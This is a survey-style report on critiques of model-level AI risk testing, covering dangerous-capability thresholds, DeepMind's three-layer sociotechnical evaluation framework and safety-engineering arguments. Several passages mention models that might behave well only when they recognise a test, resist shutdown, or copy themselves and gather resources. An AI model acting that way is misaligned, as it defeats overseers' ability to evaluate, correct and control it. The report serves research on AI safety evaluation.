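# The sociotechnical critique of model-level AI risk testing

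## Model-level risk tests and how they came to guide safety decisions

Model-level risk testing measures what an AI model can do, usually before its release, to judge how dangerous it would be. Since 2023, leading AI developers have tied major decisions to these tests, including whether to continue training a model and whether to release it to the public. The sociotechnical critique is a group of objections to this practice. "Sociotechnical" describes systems in which the interaction of people, organizations and technology determines the outcome, and the critics argue that testing the technology alone misses much of what makes it harmful or harmless. Some of the critics work in AI ethics, some in safety engineering, and some at Google DeepMind, where researchers proposed in 2023 that evaluators study how people use AI and how it affects society, as well as the technology itself.

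### A medical chatbot and its parts

A chatbot that answers medical questions is built around a model, a very large collection of numbers, set by training, that turns one piece of text into another. Patients don't use the model directly. A company adds standing instructions (such as to recommend a doctor when symptoms are severe), a filter that blocks some requests, a chat window, and perhaps a tool for searching medical journals. The model together with these additions is an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research by over 100 experts, makes the same distinction. It classifies GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software.

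A scaffold is software added around a model to give it tools, memory or a sequence of steps. The chatbot's scaffold might have the model list possible diagnoses, look each one up and then write an answer. The same model could do noticeably better this way than when it answers immediately.

The deployment context consists of the users, purposes, institutions and defences around an AI system in use. For example, a nurse at a clinic might read every chatbot answer before a patient does, or a parent might consult the same chatbot alone. The network is identical in both cases, but a wrong dose is much more likely to reach a child when no nurse checks the answer.

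Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out a model's full ability through prompting, tools or further training. A tester who asks the medical model one plain question and gets a poor answer has learned little about what it could do. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, give the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. It had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to write out intermediate reasoning steps significantly improved its performance. A test score therefore depends on both the model and the skill of the testers.

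Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the best alternative. If 40% of people find the right diagnosis with a search engine and 55% find it with a chatbot, the uplift is 15 percentage points. The figure depends heavily on the alternative, and developers have chosen different ones. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) measured added danger against search engines and textbooks, and deliberately excluded other companies' language models. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline for its biological and chemical threshold, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the independent evaluator METR.

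A frozen baseline catches small increases in risk that add up over several releases. Suppose each new model raises attackers' success rate by five percentage points over the previous model, and a developer reacts only to a jump of ten. After six releases, attackers succeed thirty points more often, yet no release has triggered a reaction. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticizes many developers' frameworks on this ground, because they measure marginal risk (the risk a model adds to what existing models and other technology already allow) against earlier AI systems.

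### From a threat to a decision

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could contribute to severe harm. A developer has reason to run one on the medical chatbot, since a model that knows enough about infections to help a doctor may also know enough to help someone who wants to cause an outbreak.

To design a test, staff and outside experts first identify a threat, deciding who might attack, by what route, and which step currently stops them. The last of these matters most because it determines what the test will contain. If would-be attackers fail for lack of laboratory skill, a quiz on biology textbooks measures very little of the risk. Developers have been vague about how they identify the step that stops attackers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework in which the developer promises to map actors, attack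 pathways, capability bottlenecks and types of harm. It gives the framework 25% for the precision of its method, partly because the developer never explained how it would identify the bottlenecks.

Next, testers build tasks that stand in for the difficult step. METR reports that, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran uplift trials with novices, tested how far the model could automate acquiring a pathogen, and scored its accuracy on LAB-Bench, an open-source set of test questions. Testers then elicit as much ability as they can from the model and compare its score with a capability threshold, a level of tested ability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or stop.

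Anthropic's 2023 policy links one threat to a test, a threshold and safety measures. The threat was a model that could copy itself, accumulate resources and keep going without human help. Testers would give the model tasks representing the basic skills this requires, and a 50% success rate across the tasks would put it over the threshold. Anthropic also counted abilities that a model would show only after further work, such as extra training, tools, a scaffold or better prompts, if that work cost less than 1% of the model's training budget. For a model over the threshold, Anthropic promised security strong enough that attackers without a state behind them would be unlikely to steal the model, and strong measures against misuse before release. It would pause training if its models' abilities got ahead of its protections.

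That score mostly leaves people out. Anthropic noted that its tasks covered what a model could do with nobody trying to stop it, and that resistance from people would significantly limit the actual risk. The omission is defensible in a trigger for precautions, since it errs towards caution. But even a "model-level" test rests on assumptions about the world, which the testers fix before they test the model. They choose a threat based on assumptions about attackers and the obstacles they face, and set a baseline based on assumptions about society's defences. Anthropic allowed in a footnote that a model might later move down a safety level if biological or cyber defences improved.

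Tests of a model's tendencies examine what it is inclined to do when nobody is pushing it. A capability test of the medical model might use every available trick to get it to write the most convincing false health claim it can, while a test of tendencies would check whether it gives false reassurance to worried users over thousands of ordinary conversations. One clear success shows that a capability exists, but showing that a bad tendency is absent takes good behaviour across a huge range of situations. Shevlane and colleagues expected this to be the hardest testing of all. They point out that a model's statement that it does not mind being shut down is poor evidence of how it would behave given a real chance to prevent the shutdown.

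### The 2023 blueprint

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (May 2023) is the clearest early statement of the idea that tests of a model should guide decisions about it. Its 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, several universities and institutes, and the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that was then testing GPT-4 and Claude. The paper deals with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable disruption of the political order. It calls for two kinds of test, one for dangerous capabilities and one for "alignment", meaning whether a model is inclined to use its capabilities harmfully. It lists nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, persuasion and the ability to tell a test from real use.

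Shevlane and colleagues link test results to danger with a rule of thumb that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, *assuming* misuse or misalignment. The assumption deliberately leaves out the deployment context. Regulators had been sorting AI by application, as in the draft EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, and Shevlane and colleagues worried that a sufficiently capable model could be dangerous in an application that looked harmless. A health regulator inspecting a medical chatbot would check its diagnoses, but probably not whether the underlying model could write malware. Shevlane and colleagues wanted both applications and models to be assessed, but their paper covers only models.

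The proposal called for tests at several points in a model's life. Before a big training run, developers would test smaller or earlier models to forecast what the big one would be able to do. During the run they would test at regular intervals, and worrying results could lead them to delay, pause, change the training method or settle for a weaker model. Before release, they would use the results to assess whether to deploy the model and with what guardrails. An appendix lists what a developer could adjust, including the number of users, the tools the model can reach, how freely it can act alone and how closely it is monitored. Developers would then widen access in stages as evidence accumulated, and they would keep testing after release because users find applications and prompts that nobody planned for.

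Deployment context does appear in this scheme, but mostly as something the developer changes in response to a score. The paper also calls for testing models with and without external tools, other models and filters, so its "model evaluation" includes some tests of AI systems.

Shevlane and colleagues left out structural risks, which depend especially heavily on how AI interacts with social, political and economic forces, because model evaluation reveals less about them. They also left out harm from models that perform important tasks incompetently, because they thought existing tests of accuracy and robustness were more relevant. This leaves out the most likely harms from the medical chatbot, such as a wrong dose (incompetence) or a health service closing clinics because the chatbot exists (a structural change). The exclusions are reasonable in a paper about catastrophes, but a decision-maker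 who takes a clean result to mean that a model is safe overlooks these harms.

The paper acknowledges that model evaluation has limits even for the risks it covers. The first is that risk depends on how an AI system interacts with a complex world. A model might use tools that other people release later, or society might turn out less resilient than expected. Evaluators may also fail to foresee how a model could cause harm. Some abilities stay hidden because nobody has found the right prompt, and a model that recognises a test might behave well only during the test. Other abilities emerge only at larger scale, which undermines forecasts from small models. Outside auditing was immature, and people might trust the results too much. The paper concludes that model evaluation is necessary but not sufficient.

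These limitations differ in kind. Better elicitation can uncover a hidden ability, and more funding can pay for an auditing profession. But evaluators cannot learn from the network itself which tools someone will connect to it next year.

### Thresholds become policy

Anthropic's policy took effect in September 2023, four months after the paper, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with frameworks of their own. METR's 2024 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes a shared structure in which the developer names threats such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, commits to testing whether its models are approaching dangerous levels of ability, and ties security and release measures to those levels. Bengio and colleagues call this pattern an "if-then commitment". Sixteen companies promised to publish such protocols at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. METR counted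 twelve developers that had done so by December 2025, nine of which used capability thresholds.

Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers acted on these commitments, applying heightened safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models had crossed a threshold. The frameworks' requirements have changed since the first versions, but their early scope was narrow. Anthropic limited its 2023 commitments to large-scale devastation that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. It wrote that "broader societal processes" in which AI plays an indirect part were important but outside the document's scope.

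The wording of thresholds can also make it unclear what a developer is measuring. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* finds that developers often fail to specify whether they mean a model's raw capability or its capability in a given environment when used by a novice or an expert. An ability to attack well-defended computers could mean something very different for a novice than for an expert.

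### A weak and a strong form of the critique

In its weak form, the critique is that model tests are insufficient. A model can pass every capability test and still do harm because of how people use it, which institution adopts it or how many conversations it has, so judging safety also requires evidence about those things. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer and more empathetic. The warmer models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, including giving unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard tests stayed about the same. The study is good evidence that ordinary quality tests can miss a harmful change. It is less directly relevant to dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure the most a model can do rather than how it usually behaves.

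Hardly anyone disputes the weak form in principle, and Shevlane and colleagues had already stated it in their own paper. People disagree about whether organizations that accept it collect the other evidence in practice, and whether that evidence can change a decision when the capability score looks acceptable.

The strong form of the critique is that model tests measure the wrong thing. Its best-known statement is *AI safety is not a model property*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024). They contend that the AI community assumes safety is a property of models, and that this seems so obvious that people rarely state it. They attribute several practices to this assumption, including companies' heavy spending on adversarial testing before release, proposals to restrict openly released models, and the search for an amount of training computation above which governments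 should step in. Trying to build a model that nobody can misuse, they write, is like trying to build a computer that nobody can use for bad things. If they are right, improving model tests would not make them measure safety.

Safety engineers have a related concern. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) observe that their field traditionally assesses a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car means particular roads, speed limits and weather. They call this approach "downstream". Frontier AI safety work, which they call "upstream", typically looks at properties that hold across applications, such as whether a model can produce bomb-making instructions.

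*AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some protective measures belong in the model and others in the AI system or the deployment context, and that blanket rules against either are unhelpful. It addresses where to intervene, which is a slightly different question from where safety resides, the subject of Narayanan and Kapoor's title. Someone could agree that the medical model is neither safe nor unsafe by itself and still think that removing its knowledge of how to make pathogens is the easiest protection available.

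Someone who accepts only the weak form of the critique can keep capability thresholds and add studies of users, monitoring after release and research on social effects. Someone who accepts the strong form has little reason to let a capability score trigger any action. The hardest case for the strong form is a low score. If the medical model cannot help a novice grow a pathogen even after testers have tried everything, it is hard to name a clinic, user or purpose that would make it dangerous in that way. A high score is much less informative, because it leaves open whether anyone will try to grow a pathogen and whether existing defences would stop them. A low score can still mislead if testers did not draw out the model's full abilities or did not think to connect a relevant tool.

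## Google DeepMind's three layers of evaluation

In October 2023, thirteen Google DeepMind researchers turned the weak form of the critique into a plan for testing generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023) calls capability tests critical but insufficient. It keeps them and adds tests of how an AI system affects the people who use it and how its widespread use affects society, the economy and the natural environment. The paper's idea that context decides whether a capability causes harm comes from system safety, a branch of engineering that treats safety as a property of a whole system in operation.

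Weidinger and colleagues use "AI system" more narrowly than this report does, to mean a trained model, possibly with further training and filters, that is ready to go into a product. They use "capability" more broadly than most safety teams do, for almost anything evaluators can learn by examining that system. The term covers Anthropic's test of whether a model can copy itself, but also a count of how often a chatbot insults people or a measurement of how much electricity it uses. In the survey results below, most of what they label "capability" is not dangerous-capability evaluation.

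### What each layer examines

The capability layer covers the AI system and its technical parts, such as its training data. Human annotators can rate the system's outputs against set criteria. A benchmark gives it a fixed set of tasks and compares its answers with the intended ones. In adversarial testing, people or other software try to provoke harmful output. For the medical chatbot, doctors could rate its advice, a benchmark could score its answers to exam questions, and testers could try to make it recommend a dangerous dose.

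The human interaction layer covers people who use the AI system or see what it produces. An evaluator might study whether patients understand the chatbot's advice or trust it too much, or whether the chatbot works worse for some groups than others. Evaluation at this layer always needs human participants, and Weidinger and colleagues thought AI simulations of participants were too immature to inform serious decisions. Behavioural experiments isolate a general mechanism, for example by randomly assigning people a friendly or a neutral chatbot and comparing how much wrong advice they accept. User research looks at a specific product, through interviews or by watching people work with it. Passive monitoring examines how people use a product after release. It captures real behaviour but rarely shows what caused it.

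The systemic impact layer covers the institutions, markets and environments around an AI system. Some effects appear only when many people adopt the same technology. If millions of people draft their essays with one chatbot, their writing may become more alike, even if each is happy with the help. The setting can also be small, such as one hospital whose staff change how they care for patients after adopting a chatbot. Evaluators can run a pilot, assess impacts before or after release, or use forecasts and simulations.

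Weidinger and colleagues want evaluators to follow the same risk through all three layers, and they use dangerous biological information as an example. At the capability layer, evaluators check whether a model can produce it. At the human interaction layer, they might measure how likely people are to assemble a dangerous compound by accident while using the AI system as a lab assistant, or how hard it is to use the system for harm. At the systemic impact layer, they could model how a resulting biological agent might spread. Under this scheme, Anthropic's uplift trials with novices count as human interaction evaluation, so developers' tests for catastrophic risk were never confined to the capability layer, although test designers choose the tasks in such trials.

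The layers are not ranked, and evaluators can work on them in any order, without a system having to pass at one layer before it is tested at another. Before a new AI system is finished, a developer can inspect training data, a psychologist can study why people trust chatbots, and an economist can examine the effects of an earlier technology. This flexibility holds for forecasts and for evidence from similar technologies, but less well for the effects of the new system itself. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge in their case study that evaluators can measure societal harms empirically only after release.

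The boundaries between the layers are also gradual. An adversarial tester who records which prompts produce instructions for a weapon is testing capability. If the tester also records how long the attempt took and how frustrating it was, the same session provides evidence about human interaction. Social conditions can affect results at the capability layer, because annotators' opinions and backgrounds shape the data that developers use to adapt a model.

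### Following misinformation through the layers

In the paper's appendix, Weidinger and colleagues work through misinformation in detail. They first break this broad harm into narrower concepts that evaluators can measure.

At the capability layer, the obvious concept to test is factuality. The TruthfulQA benchmark measures how often a model gives false answers that it learned by imitating human writing. Other tests compare a model's statements with sources such as Wikipedia, or ask annotators whether a source supports each statement. These methods work least well where people dispute the truth or where knowledge is changing quickly, as with Covid-19. Checks for a supporting source also do not test whether the source is trustworthy.

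Whether content is factual is a poor guide to whether it misleads people. A fake video of a cat scuba diving is unlikely to fool anyone, while a genuine photograph with a false caption can fool many people. Weidinger and colleagues therefore propose also measuring credibility and social relevance at the capability layer. Automated scores can estimate how closely generated images resemble real ones, but critics have found that these scores match human judgements of quality poorly. Experts could identify especially risky content, such as a fabricated video of police brutality shortly before an election. But whether someone believes the video also depends on what they already think and how much they trust its source, which an evaluator can't learn from the video alone.

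Evaluators at the human interaction layer can measure whether people are actually deceived or change their minds. Weidinger and colleagues cite several studies in which AI-generated misinformation deceived people more easily than human-written misinformation. They also cite Bai and colleagues, who found AI-generated texts more persuasive than human-written ones on a range of policy issues. Such studies can also show who is vulnerable. Lovato and colleagues found that people were better at spotting deepfake videos when the person on screen matched their own demographic group. The same video therefore carries different risks for different viewers, which a single realism score would not show.

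Human experiments can also reveal problems with a safeguard. Suppose a company labels the AI-generated images that it detects. A technical test would measure what share of them the company caught, but not how the labels affect people's trust in the images it missed. Pennycook and colleagues found that labelling some content as false can make unlabelled content seem more accurate, so the missed images could mislead people more than if there were no labels. Weidinger and colleagues noted in 2023 that researchers still needed to test this effect for generative AI, so it was not yet a reason to abandon labels.

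The case study uses public trust and the amount of synthetic content in circulation to assess effects on shared sources of information, because output tests and short experiments with individuals cannot show these effects. Researchers could repeat large surveys of trust in news and political institutions as people adopt AI. They could also measure changes in public resources, as Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues did when they compared activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, between places with different levels of access to a generative AI system. An experiment might show that chatbots gave good answers to every programmer who asked, but not detect that fewer people were posting answers for others to read.

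Weidinger and colleagues also put watermark tests at the systemic impact layer. A watermark is a hidden signal that identifies content as AI-generated, and simple changes such as cropping or resizing an image can make it undetectable. This placement is odd, since checking whether a watermark survives cropping tests a technical component. It makes sense only if the harm under study is the spread of unidentified synthetic content.

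The case study makes a good argument that the three layers answer different questions, but its evidence comes from many separate studies, some of them about social media rather than generative AI. Weidinger and colleagues did not evaluate one AI system at all three layers and compare the result with a judgement based on capability tests alone, so it is unclear how often the extra layers would have changed a release decision.

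Adding layers also does not fix a bad measurement. Weidinger and colleagues cite a benchmark for harmful stereotypes that relied on associations between pairs of words. Blodgett and colleagues found that some pairs were innocuous, such as "Norwegian" and "salmon", so a model could score badly for making a harmless association. A survey of users with poorly chosen questions would fail in the same way. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, treat this as a problem that the social sciences have long studied, and propose a framework based on their measurement theory for evaluating the capabilities, behaviours and impacts of generative AI. They want people with different kinds of expertise to debate what a concept means before anyone builds the test.

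### An earlier proposal with two parts

Four months before the DeepMind paper, a group led by Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the researcher Zeerak Talat proposed dividing evaluation into two parts in *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (2023). The first part covers what evaluators can test in a "base system", which has no set application yet, and the second covers what they can test only among people and in society. The group drew on workshops with thirty experts from industry, universities, civil society and government.

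"Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society" lists seven categories for the base system. Four concern how the system behaves or handles data: stereotypes and other bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, and privacy. The other three are financial costs, environmental costs, and the labour of people who prepare data and moderate content. The paper lists five categories for society: trustworthiness and autonomy; inequality, marginalization and violence; concentration of authority; labour and creativity; and ecosystem and environment.

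The main difference between the two frameworks is that Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind follow a single risk from layer to layer, while Solaiman and colleagues examine different topics at each level, such as privacy in the base system and concentration of authority in society. Solaiman and colleagues connect each technical category to at least one social category, so that evaluators who find biased outputs can go on to look at inequality. Weidinger and colleagues also separate the people who use an AI system from the society around them, which helps with cases like Stack Overflow, where individual users may benefit while a public resource declines. Solaiman and colleagues offer a more concrete checklist, and they make it harder to forget the workers behind a model, whom a test of its outputs could easily miss.

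Solaiman and colleagues limited their proposal to harms already documented or that follow directly from current and emerging methods. Weidinger and colleagues also wanted to cover the extreme risks that Shevlane and colleagues had described a few months earlier, and hoped that a single framework would unite researchers who study present harms with those who worry about catastrophes. The DeepMind framework is therefore more relevant to the dispute over dangerous-capability evaluations.

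Both groups defend testing the technology in isolation. Solaiman and colleagues say that tests without context give only narrow insights but can find patterns that are unacceptable in any setting. For example, a model that reveals private medical records from its training data has a serious fault whether a hospital or a games company uses it.

### What the survey counted

Weidinger and colleagues also surveyed how much evaluation already existed at each layer. They collected every relevant benchmark and evaluation method that they and their reviewers knew of up to 10 October 2023. To qualify, an academic paper or online report had to contain an evaluation and describe its results on a generative AI system. An evaluation could be a set of inputs with a metric, or a method such as adversarial testing or a user study. The team then sorted the evaluations by output type, harm area and layer.

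*Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023), Google DeepMind's summary of the paper, reports that 85.6% of evaluations were at the capability layer, 9.1% at human interaction and 5.3% at systemic impact. About three quarters of all evaluations covered text. The team found four public evaluations of audio and none of video, although AI that could produce convincing speech and music already existed. Coverage was uneven even for harms with many evaluations. Of the 83 evaluations of representation harms, such as stereotyping, 17% dealt with associations between binary gender and occupation.

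These percentages are shares of publications and don't measure effort or influence. An automated benchmark that took a month to build counts the same as a user study that took a year, and because benchmarks take fewer resources, people will probably always publish more of them. The inclusion rules also lower the share of systemic studies, because they exclude research on social media and other technologies if nobody had yet applied it to generative AI. ChatGPT had also been public for less than a year at the time, which left little time for research on its social effects. The figures therefore don't show that 85.6% is too high or what the right share would be.

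Weidinger and colleagues point out that the number of evaluations in an area cannot show whether coverage is adequate, but that having none means nobody can currently evaluate that risk with existing tools. The survey's overall percentages are therefore less informative than its findings of four audio tests, no video tests, and thin coverage of whole harm areas, such as threats to people's autonomy and damage to the economy or environment.

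The earlier count covered only evaluations that a group of colleagues knew about, a weakness that much of the same team addressed the following year. For *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, a peer-reviewed conference paper, Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) searched academic databases and the websites of AI policy organizations for work published between 1 January 2018 and 15 December 2023. They also read developers' documentation, followed citations, and invited submissions through an online form. They found more than 200 evaluations, and again most examined the model's outputs in isolation. Studies of people or society were more common for some harms, notably socioeconomic and environmental harms and damage to human autonomy.

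The better search makes it less likely that the imbalance came from what the first team happened to read. But largely the same researchers sorted the evaluations using the same three layers, so this is not an independent replication. They also searched only in English and did not check the quality of what they included, so a badly designed user study would still count towards the human interaction layer.

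The 2023 shares predate many of today's models, products and safety teams, and nobody appears to have repeated the count by layer since. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), the closest recent survey, examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing models and 248 sources from after release, gathered between July and October 2025. It used the seven base-system categories of Solaiman and colleagues and deliberately left out evaluations of people and society, so its results cannot show whether the 9.1% and 5.3% have grown.

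Even at the technical level, Reuel and colleagues found that developers' reports on social impact were sparse and often superficial, and that reporting on bias and environmental impact was declining. Outside researchers covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more thoroughly, but only developers can report authoritatively on matters such as the sources of their data and the work of their content moderators. Developers said in interviews that they gave such disclosures low priority unless the information helped sell the product or meet a legal requirement. So the shortage that Weidinger and colleagues identified in 2023 existed at the technical level too, where many social harms that evaluators can examine in a model alone went unreported.

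### Whether technical measurements track harm

Weidinger and colleagues describe capability results as early indicators of possible harm. This implies a link between what evaluators measure in a model and what later happens to people. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues looked for that link in AI ethics research in *Measuring What Matters* (2025). They collected 791 measures from 257 academic papers and recorded which part of an AI system each one examined, what hazard (a condition that could lead to harm) it might signal, and what harm might follow.

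Of the measures, 57.3% examined the model, 42.6% examined its outputs, and a quarter examined the interaction between users and outputs. These categories overlap. The last share is larger than the 9.1% in the DeepMind survey, but the two are not comparable. Rismani and colleagues focused on AI built for specific applications, such as lending or recommending music, and their main database search ended in August 2023. The gap could reflect a difference between older, specialized AI and generative AI as easily as any change over time.

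The more important finding is that no paper in the collection traced a measurement of a component to a harm that users later experienced. One of the measures, the HONEST score, is the proportion of a model's sentence completions that contain offensive language. It measures the model's output, but not who would read the offensive sentences or how those readers would be affected. An equivalent gap for the medical chatbot would be scoring its wrong answers without studying whether patients acted on them.

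This finding supports studying people directly, since researchers had rarely shown that technical scores were good substitutes. It also creates a difficulty for the layered framework, because evaluators cannot tell how much weight a capability result deserves if nobody has measured how strongly it predicts a result at the human interaction layer. They can test a model at both layers and compare the results, but they have little basis for predicting one from the other for the next model.

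### Who should run which tests

Weidinger and colleagues give model developers the main responsibility for the capability layer, because developers know the model best and control access to it before release. Companies that build applications are best placed to study their own users. Governments, civic groups and other outside organizations are often best placed to study systemic impact because they have specialist knowledge of areas such as public health and can follow effects over many years. Weidinger and Isaac also give public authorities a role at the human interaction layer.

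Each party has a main responsibility, though not an exclusive one. For the medical chatbot, the model's developer would test whether the model knows safe doses, the company selling the chatbot would study how patients use it, and a health ministry would watch for changes in care across the country. Where one company builds both the model and the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, it has the first two responsibilities.

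The ministry would immediately have trouble getting data. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that application companies are well placed to study systemic impact because they hold private records of how people use their products. Yet the outside bodies with the strongest duty to the public may see none of those records. Public statistics can show that fewer patients are visiting clinics, but not what the chatbot told them. If these bodies can't get usage data, responsibility for the systemic layer could fall to the people least able to evaluate it.

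The capability layer has a different conflict, because developers have the knowledge to test a model but also an interest in the result. If they test it against the same benchmark throughout training, they tend to optimize for that benchmark, and it stops being good evidence of anything else. Weidinger and colleagues therefore separate tests that guide development from tests that give assurance about safety. They want people outside the development team to run the assurance tests and keep the tests secret from that team. They also want the results to reach decision-makers early enough to influence their decisions.

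The framework does not replace the tests from the previous section. Weidinger and colleagues call capability evaluation a core piece of safety evaluation and criticize only the practice of relying on it alone. An evaluator following their framework could run every dangerous-capability evaluation that Shevlane and colleagues proposed, so the framework does not support the strong form of the critique.

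### From several results to one decision

Weidinger and colleagues say that integrating the results from all three layers gives a comprehensive evaluation of safety, but they do not explain how to do it. For some harms, the results can be combined by calculation. Suppose that the medical chatbot gives a wrong dose in 20 of every 1,000 answers and patients catch half of these errors, leaving 10 uncaught. The company then improves the model so that only 12 answers per 1,000 are wrong. But the new version sounds more confident, and patients catch only two of the errors, so 10 still go uncaught. An evaluator with only the capability score would report that errors had fallen by 40%, while an evaluator with both results could see that patients were no safer.

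The calculation works because a wrong answer and a patient's failure to notice it are steps towards the same injury. It breaks down once the systemic layer is included. Suppose the chatbot also helps people in remote areas who had no doctor, but leads a health service to close clinics elsewhere. Wrong doses, easier access to advice and closed clinics have no common unit, and there is no obvious rule for trading them off. Weidinger and colleagues recommend combining different methods and comparing their results. This helps when several tests measure the same thing, but it doesn't show how to weigh different kinds of gain and loss, even when the results agree.

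*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* also leaves open when an AI system is safe enough. It argues that acceptable performance should vary by use, since factual errors matter more in a tool for reading the news than in one for writing fiction. Because the choice of thresholds depends on values, it calls for legitimate public or expert processes to set them. This is a reasonable account of who should decide, but it gives evaluators no way to tell whether their results are good or bad.

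The same gap is common across the field. In the collection that Rismani and colleagues assembled, only 26.9% of measures came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and few of those papers discussed where to set a threshold. The capability thresholds in developers' policies seem clearer. Anthropic's 2023 threshold for self-copying models covered a narrow danger, but staff could tell from it what result would trigger new protections. A developer that adopts the three layers without adding rules for responding to results gets a broader picture of harm but loses some of that clarity.

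A rule would also have to settle conflicts between layers. If a model can explain how to make a pathogen but novices in a trial fail to follow the explanation, a developer might reasonably release the model, or might worry that a more skilled person would succeed. If a chatbot passes every capability test but users become dependent on it, a developer needs to know whether the dependence alone is enough to delay release. Weidinger and colleagues say that organizations must be ready to delay, stop or suspend an AI system when they detect a risk, but not which results at which layer should lead to that decision.

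### The price of waiting for people and society

The later layers are slow and expensive. Behavioural experiments need participants, ethical review and expertise that AI companies may not have, and they often recruit from a narrow group of educated people in rich countries. Small studies also miss rare harms. If a chatbot seriously harmed one in 10,000 users, a trial with 1,000 participants would have about a 90% chance of including no such case, but the chatbot would harm 10,000 people if 100 million used it. Detecting the harm reliably would take tens of thousands of participants.

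Studying social effects takes longer still. Pilots show what happens in one hospital or company, but the result may change once every competitor adopts the same tool. Assessments after release can use real economic data, but Weidinger and colleagues concede that this evidence comes too late to guide the release itself. Forecasts can be made before release but depend on assumptions. An economist can estimate which jobs contain tasks that AI can do, for example, without knowing whether the workers will become more productive or lose their jobs.

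Capability tests have a practical advantage that doesn't depend on their accuracy. A developer can run a benchmark repeatedly during training and change the model if the result is bad. A year-long study of users might give a much better picture of harm, but the developer could have replaced the model before the study ends. The study would still be useful if it found a general mechanism, such as people trusting confident answers, that also applies to the replacement. It would be much less useful for certifying that a particular model is safe.

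Weidinger and colleagues respond by spreading evaluation across the whole life of an AI system, accepting rough evidence early and gathering better evidence later. Before release, evaluators can map likely uses and start with the most dangerous ones, study comparable technologies, and run small trials. After release, they can monitor use and record incidents, provided the company can update or withdraw the product when something goes wrong. Many companies already employ user researchers, usually to improve products. Weidinger and colleagues suggest having them work on safety too, which would cost far less than building a new group.

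## The argument from safety engineering

Weidinger and colleagues took from system safety the idea that context decides whether a capability causes harm, and they kept capability tests as one layer of three. Some safety engineers draw a harsher conclusion from the same idea. They follow Nancy Leveson, an MIT computer scientist who has spent decades studying how software contributes to accidents. Their case against relying on model tests has four steps:

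1. Accidents can occur when every part of a system meets its specification.
2. Safety therefore belongs to the whole system in operation, not to its parts.
3. A model is one part of such a system.
4. So no test of a model establishes safety.

"System" has a broader meaning in this argument than in "AI system". To a safety engineer, the system includes the medical chatbot's model and filters, as well as the patient, the nurse, the clinic's procedures and the health regulator.

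The argument also depends on what "establishes" means in the fourth step. If it means "is enough to show", the conclusion is the weak form of the critique, which Shevlane and colleagues accepted in 2023. Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology goes further and holds that nobody can make any claim about safety without a context of use. This is close to the strong form, which the first three steps don't support by themselves. For example, passing a brake test can't establish that a car is safe, but failing one shows that it is dangerous on any road.

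### Accidents without a broken part

Slides from a 2018 talk hosted by INCOSE, a professional body for systems engineers, describe a spacecraft whose software wrongly registered a landing and shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. The engines shut down as commanded and the software followed its rule for detecting a landing, but nobody had made sure that the software could distinguish a real landing from a false signal.

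The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, are messier and closer to the situation in AI. Boeing had put new engines on an old airliner and added a software subsystem that could push the nose down automatically. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) reports that Boeing argued to regulators that the subsystem's good record on a military tanker was enough evidence to use it on the MAX. The subsystem worked differently on the tanker in important ways, and Boeing did not tell the pilots about it. Dobbe (2022) adds in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* that competition drove Boeing to skip checks on how the new engines would affect the plane's automatic behaviour. The pilots could not pull out of the dives, and regulators grounded the fleet for well over a year.

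Treating a model's test results as evidence about every product built on it repeats Boeing's reasoning about the tanker. But the crashes only partly support the first step, because on both flights a failed sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. The software also had a weakness of its own, since it relied on a single sensor. Engineers could have found that weakness on a test bench by feeding the software false readings, but the bench could not have shown them how pilots who had never heard of the subsystem would react.

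Kroll and colleagues also cite Chernobyl as a disaster without a specific failed component. The example is less clear-cut than they suggest, since by their own account engineers had changed the reactor's control rods and kept inadequate records of the changes. So accidents can happen without a failed component, but the argument's first step doesn't establish how often they do, and broken parts also cause many accidents.

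Applying the step to AI raises a further difficulty. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) treats it as a critical point that an AI might operate exactly as its developers trained it and still lead to hazards. But operating as trained is different from meeting a specification. A valve must open at a specified pressure, but no document specifies the right answer to everything a patient might type. Dobbe quotes Leveson's observation that nearly all serious software accidents of the previous twenty years came from flawed requirements, not coding errors. He considers large language models an especially bad case because their flexibility makes it so hard to impose requirements on them at all. This difficulty makes the engineers' worry about models more pressing, but it weakens the analogy with accidents in which each part demonstrably did its job.

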